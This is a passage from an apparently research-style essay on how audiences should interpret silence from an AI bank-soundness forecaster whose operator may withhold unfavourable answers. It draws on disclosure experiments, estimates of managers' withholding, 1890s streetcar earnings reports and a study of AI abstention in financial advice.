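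Leaving silences out of the record can therefore hurt the operator later. Suppose the AI answered three questions and was ignorant about three others, and consider again the depositors who thought p was either 0.5 or 0.95. If they saw only the answers, they would put average p at 0.893 and estimate 0.247 after the next silence. If they saw all six results and knew that the silences came from ignorance, average p would be barely above 0.5 and the estimate would be 0.413. Deleting the silences makes the AI look more competent, but it also removes the evidence that the AI is often ignorant.

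The operator may also select by the content of the news, and checking accuracy won't reveal this. At p = 0.9, a strategic AI that ignores its reputation publishes only values above 0.240, all of them correct. Depositors can learn more from the published values. If a candid AI published ten forecasts about typical banks, all ten would be above 0.240 only about 6% of the time, so such a record is a reason to suspect selection. Depositors would need to know that the banks were typical, since an AI asked mainly about strong banks would have a similar record without hiding anything. A strategic operator that understood the test could also pass it by publishing an occasional forecast below 0.240.

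Depositors can learn more if they know every question in advance and see a result for each, including "no answer". They can then count the silences and, once they learn the banks' condition, compare the silences about weak banks with those about strong ones. With p = 0.9, a candid AI whose ignorance is unrelated to soundness is silent about 10% of the banks above 0.240 and 10% of those below, while a strategic AI is silent about 10% of those above and all of those below.

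## Do people in practice read silence as the models say?

The depositors in the bank example have so far reasoned correctly about silence, but in laboratory experiments people are often less suspicious of it than they should be, at least when they know that the sender has the answer.

### When the sender certainly knows

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 324 people at Harvard Business School play a game much like the bank example with five values. A computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to the sender, who could report it or stay silent but couldn't misreport it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Receivers knew that the sender had seen the number, so by the unraveling argument they should have treated silence as a 1.

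Senders reported more than 90% of 4s and 5s and more than 80% of 3s, but only 44.5% of 2s and 11% of 1s. Hiding a 2 usually benefited the sender, because receivers without regular feedback guessed a little above 2 when they heard nothing. The table shows their guesses on the bank's scale, where a 1 becomes 0 and a 5 becomes 1.

| Version of the game | Players | Average guess after silence | Same guess on the bank's scale |
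|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no feedback | 114 | 2.243 | 0.31 |
| Changing roles, no feedback | 120 | 2.283 | 0.32 |
| Changing roles, feedback after every round | 90 | 1.897 | 0.22 |

An observer who assumed that these receivers reasoned correctly would wrongly conclude that they doubted the sender's knowledge. In the five-value bank example, a silence estimate of 0.31 implies that depositors who reason correctly give the AI about a 72% chance of knowing the answer. The receivers in the first row knew that the chance was 100%. Receivers who are not suspicious enough of silence can therefore give the same estimate as receivers who doubt that the sender knows the answer.

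To find the source of the error, Jin and colleagues asked the players what they thought others had done. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately. Receivers knew that hardly anyone reported a 1, but they underestimated how often senders reported 2s and 3s. In the version with changing roles and no feedback, for example, they thought senders had reported 27.7% of 2s; the true figure was 42.6%. They therefore overestimated how often a silent sender had a 2 or a 3. Playing as senders themselves didn't correct this, and in a separate task, paying receivers ten times as much didn't reduce their percentage losses.

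Feedback did help in the third version, where players learned the true number after every round. By the last 15 of the 45 rounds, receivers had almost stopped guessing too high. But when Jin and colleagues showed players a summary of how often senders had reported each number, guesses in the next five rounds didn't fall. Receivers seem to have needed to see their own mistakes one at a time. A depositor rarely gets that kind of feedback, because nobody announces afterwards what a silent AI knew.

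Receivers were even less suspicious of silence in a more recent experiment, reported in Farina and Leccese's *Hiding a Flaw?* (2025). It used the same five numbers, and guesses after silence were close to 3, the average of all five, as if silence carried almost no information. In another version, each sender had two numbers and could report one and omit the other. An omission next to a reported number should look suspicious, and senders expected it to. They reported 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, up from 16.5% with a single number, but receivers' guesses about the missing numbers hardly changed. A forecaster that publishes part of its evidence may therefore worry about suspicion that its audience doesn't feel.

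According to Farina and Leccese, unraveling was still incomplete when Montero and Sheth (2019), in *Naivety about hidden information*, added realistic features to the bare number game. People may also be less suspicious of silence when suspicion would lead them to a conclusion they dislike. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet found that receivers were less skeptical when the skeptical conclusion reflected badly on them, but no more skeptical than in a neutral game when it was flattering. Depositors who want to believe they chose a sound bank might likewise give a silent AI the benefit of the doubt, although that experiment concerned people's self-image rather than their savings.

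### When the sender may not know

Far fewer experiments let the sender be ignorant, the case that matters most for a forecaster. The earliest is King and Wallin's *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown* (1991). A seller who might not know an asset's quality decided whether to disclose it, and buyers then bid against each other. Dickhaut and colleagues (2003) extended the design to sellers with partial information and to messages that revealed only part of what a seller knew.

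Farina and Leccese describe both experiments' results as broadly in line with theory, and Jansen and Pollak (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, describe King and Wallin's sellers as disclosing selectively. These results support the threshold model's central prediction about senders, that they publish good news and withhold bad news when their silence could mean they know nothing. They support the predicted silence estimate less strongly, because sellers would disclose selectively even if buyers marked down silent sellers by too little. Jin and colleagues add that auctions can introduce biases of their own, so bids are an imperfect measure of what buyers inferred.

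In Jansen and Pollak's experiment, two firms competed in a market where demand was either low or high. A firm might not learn which, and if it didn't, it couldn't prove that. When the firms competed by choosing how much to produce, players more often disclosed low demand, which would discourage a rival from producing, and hid high demand. When they competed on price, players did the reverse, since news of high demand encourages a rival to charge more. The players therefore understood that what to hide depends on what the sender wants the audience to do.

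Their output and price choices were also largely consistent with the theory, which suggests they drew sensible conclusions from a rival's silence. But the experiment had only two levels of demand, so it couldn't test the threshold model's prediction of where between bad and good news a sender begins to speak.

Behaviour may also look closer to theory in these experiments simply because doubt makes naive receivers less wrong. Suppose depositors always rate a silent bank at 0.5, the average for all banks, so an AI that knows its bank is below 0.5 stays silent. If the AI always knows the answer, silent banks average 0.25 and depositors overrate them by 0.25. If the AI knows only half the time (p = 0.5), silent banks average 0.417 and depositors overrate them by 0.083.

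Most receivers are neither fully naive nor fully skeptical. In a version of Jin and colleagues' game with ten numbers and 84 players, the hidden numbers averaged 2.616 and receivers guessed 3.419 on average. Their guesses were about 72% of the way from the overall average of 5.5 to the true average of the hidden numbers. The next table applies a similar shortfall to the bank example, assuming that depositors move 70% of the way from 0.5 to the true average for silent banks, and that operators know this and hide whatever they benefit from hiding.

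| Informed probability p | Silence estimate, correct reasoning | Silence estimate, 70% adjustment | True average of silent banks with 70% adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.440 | 0.414 |
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 0.324 | 0.248 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.247 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.231 | 0.115 |

The shortfall hardly matters at p = 0.5, but at p = 1 it lets an operator hide every bank below 0.231, even though there is no doubt about what the AI knows. If people reason this way, growing trust in an AI's competence makes its silence less damaging than the models predict, and depositors lose out by overrating the banks it is silent about. Nobody has shown that the 70% figure applies to games with ignorant senders, so the table is a more reliable guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

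### Estimating what silent managers knew

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't see whether a silent manager had a forecast to give. They have to infer it from the forecasts that managers did issue.

In the bank example, suppose an observer sees AIs publish values for 41% of banks, all of them above 0.37. Those values cover only the top 63% of the scale. If banks' values are spread evenly across the scale and the AIs are equally likely to know about weak and strong banks, the AIs must know about 0.41/0.63, or 65%, of all banks. They are silent about 59% of banks, which consists of the 35% whose values they don't know and the 24% whose values they are hiding.

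Real forecasts have no such clean cutoff, and a firm's situation carries over from year to year. Researchers therefore model how managers decide, try different values for what researchers can't observe, and keep the values that best reproduce the actual pattern of forecasts and silences. The results depend on what silence can mean in the model.

Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020), in *How often do managers withhold information?*, applied this method to annual earnings forecasts. In their model, managers care about the share price, and investors are unsure whether a manager has information. A manager who has information now is likely to have it later. They estimate that managers face a disclosure friction 35% of the time, that informed managers withhold what they know 17% of the time, and that 24% of silent managers have information.

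These figures are consistent if a manager facing a friction has nothing to disclose. Such managers make up 35% of all cases, and informed managers who withhold make up another 11% (17% of the remaining 65%), so about a quarter of silent managers are withholding information.

The basic bank model predicts more hiding than the estimates for managers show. With p = 0.65, 37% of informed AIs would stay silent, and 41% of silent AIs would be hiding something. The model would match the estimates if about 60% of informed AIs were candid, but other explanations would fit equally well. Bertomeu and colleagues also find that managers' concern for the share price reduces strategic withholding by a third, because investors respond to that concern by being more skeptical of silence.

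*The dynamics of concealment* (Bertomeu, Marinovic and colleagues, 2022) uses a different model and estimates that 80% of US firms manage information strategically, that managers know more than outsiders about half the time, and that firms conceal information about 40% of the time. The last figure presumably covers only the occasions when managers have information, since otherwise they would be hiding four fifths of what they knew.

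On that reading, informed managers hide news 40% of the time in the later estimate, compared with 17% in the earlier one. The two estimates are much closer on how suspicious a silence should be. In the later one, half of managers are uninformed and another fifth are hiding something, so about 29% of silent managers have information, compared with 24% in the earlier one. The gap is small because the later estimate also has more uninformed managers.

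A likely reason for the gap is that the models explain persistent silence differently. The 2020 model lets a manager remain uninformed for years, so a long silence can be innocent. The 2022 model centres on the reputations managers build over time, which give an informed manager another reason to stay quiet. A third explanation is that forecasts are costly to issue, and Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu estimated that cost in 2026. Similar records of silence can therefore support different conclusions about what managers knew.

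Estimates of the harm to investors also differ. Bertomeu and colleagues (2020) estimate that withholding increases investors' uncertainty about earnings by 3%, while Bertomeu and colleagues (2022) estimate that concealment increases market uncertainty by just under 8%. Both increases are small relative to how often managers stay silent, because in both estimates most silent managers had nothing to disclose.

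These estimates are better evidence about managers than about investors. Models of this kind usually assume that investors interpret silence correctly, and work out from that what managers would hide. If investors were as trusting as the receivers at Harvard, managers would gain more by hiding bad news, and the estimates could be wrong.

### Companies that learned to disclose

In the 1890s, American streetcar companies were switching to electricity and needed outside investors. No law required them to publish their earnings. In March 1895 the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, the main financial newspaper of the time, began a quarterly supplement that covered almost every streetcar company in the country and printed the earnings of those willing to supply them. In *Learning to Disclose*, Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos (2020) followed the companies through the supplement's first eight issues.

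The conditions for unraveling were unusually good. Investors could assume that a company knew its own earnings, so they had no reason to attribute its silence to ignorance. Companies had little to lose by disclosing, because subscribers paid for the supplement and local competitors could already see how full the streetcars were. The newspaper also worked to check its figures, and investors evidently relied on them, since earnings relative to invested capital explained 58% of the variation in share valuations between companies.

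Even so, about a quarter of the companies left their earnings out of the first issue. Almost all of these had disclosed them by the eighth, in November 1896. The stronger silent companies tended to disclose first, so the average quality of those still silent fell from quarter to quarter. In the original unraveling argument, depositors work through these steps in their heads before anyone speaks, whereas here the steps took nearly two years.

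Bourveau and colleagues attribute the delay to companies reasoning different numbers of steps ahead, which economists call level-k thinking. Companies at level 0 disclose at random. A company at level 1 assumes all the others do this, so it expects investors to treat silence as average and discloses only if it is better than average. A company at level 2 expects the better half to disclose, so it lowers its own cutoff. On the bank's scale, the cutoffs would be 0.5 at level 1, 0.25 at level 2 and 0.125 at level 3.

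Their estimates suggest that many companies began at low levels of reasoning and moved up as they watched one another. This account fits the data significantly better than one in which every company reasoned perfectly from the start. The result remains after allowing for a common disclosure cost and for changes in competition and fundraising. They acknowledge that other kinds of learning could produce the same pattern, for example if companies started with different beliefs and revised them.

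The companies seem to have made the mistake here. Bourveau and colleagues think investors already understood the link between disclosure and value from their experience with railroads. At Harvard, the receivers were too trusting, and the senders correctly expected this. Unraveling can therefore stall because the audience is too trusting, or because senders wrongly expect it to be.

The streetcar companies' lesson would be harder for an AI's operator to learn, because an AI usually answers one person at a time and its operator may never find out what that person concluded from a refusal. Each streetcar company could see every quarter which others had published, and could see from share prices how investors responded. The streetcar evidence also can't show how doubt about a forecaster's knowledge affects an audience, because nobody doubted that the companies knew their earnings.

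### How people respond to an AI that abstains

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people treat an AI system that sometimes declines to answer, whereas most research on AI abstention has studied when a model should decline. The researchers recruited 600 people online and analysed data from the 455 who passed their checks.

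Each participant made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Every question had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw a message from the AI, and could then change their minds. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

The AI gave one group advice every time. It withheld advice from the other group on two of questions three to six, displaying "No advice available." On the last two questions, the AI always recommended to both groups a good option other than the one the participant had chosen. Wolczynski and colleagues measured how often participants switched to it.

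| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (top 30%) | 38.2% accepted | 53.3% accepted |
| Everyone else | 73.4% accepted | 68.1% accepted |

The difference between experts' and non-experts' responses to abstention is statistically significant (p = 0.016 with controls), but the fall among non-experts could be due to chance. Only 115 participants counted as experts, based on how they rated their own financial skill. The accuracy of participants' first answers didn't predict how they responded to abstention.

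Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in experts' acceptance of AI advice more than it increased acceptance. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always received advice went from accepting it 56.7% of the time to 41.4% over the session, while those whose AI sometimes abstained went from 60.6% to 67.2%, a rise that could be chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort, since experts whose AI sometimes abstained reported less strain in weighing its advice. But in their own analysis, reduced strain accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the gain, leaving most of it unexplained, and participants reported the strain only after they had finished.

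The experiment doesn't test whether people read silence as bad news. The AI abstained at random, so its silence carried no information about which option was best. The instructions also said that the AI offers recommendations when its input is judged beneficial, and a participant who believed this could reasonably take "No advice available" to mean that the AI had nothing useful to add. Nobody in the experiment stood to gain by withholding advice, and participants never had to estimate anything that might have been withheld.

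One of the checks does concern competence. If abstaining had made the AI seem more selective and therefore more reliable, experts should have become more confident in the advice it did give. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign of this. They also cite earlier studies in which users found safety refusals frustrating, but people can be frustrated by a refusal without suspecting that it conceals anything.

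### An experiment that would test it

A direct test would change only the reason for the silence. Participants would estimate the soundness of a series of banks, knowing how often the AI has the answer. In one group, the AI would report every answer it had, so it would be silent only when it had none. In the other, a person paid according to the participants' estimates would play the operator and could block any answer. Both groups would see the same message, "No forecast available", when they received no answer. Participants would earn more for a smaller squared error, which rewards them for stating the average they expect.

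When the AI is candid, participants should keep their estimate at 0.5 after silence. When an operator can block its answers, the threshold model predicts an estimate of 0.414 if the AI knows half the time and 0.240 if it knows nine times in ten. The experimenters would know the true average of the silent banks, so they could tell whether participants were too trusting or were responding correctly to operators who hide less than the model predicts.

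Parts of this design already exist. *Strategic Disclosure of Risky Prospects* describes a market experiment in which sellers revealed one of an asset's two possible outcomes. It reports that buyers bid less when sellers chose which outcome to reveal than they did in a control condition. Farina and Leccese cite two later experiments that compare evidence chosen by a sender with evidence chosen at random. The new design would add an AI that might be ignorant and an operator who might be hiding what the AI knows.

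Another group could see a reason for the silence, like the one Wolczynski and colleagues gave. In theory, the reason should not change the group's estimates when an operator can block answers, because an operator with bad news could give the same reason. If the estimates rose anyway, operators could make silence less damaging by giving an explanation that nobody can check.

The experiment could also vary whether participants think the AI or its operator controls publication. Avoyan and Onuchic found in *How Do Groups Speak and How Are They Understood?* that when a group discloses nothing, receivers are more skeptical of the members with more power over the decision. People might therefore trust a silent AI less if they believe it decides what to publish, even when its operator has the final say.

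The smallest predicted difference, between 0.5 and 0.414, would need the largest sample. About 130 participants per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming each gave one estimate after a silence and individual estimates had a standard deviation of 0.25. At p = 0.9, about 15 per group would be enough. Repeating the task over many rounds would show whether people learn. After each round, some participants could be told whether the silent AI had known the answer, while others could be told only what happened to the bank, which is usually all a real depositor would see.
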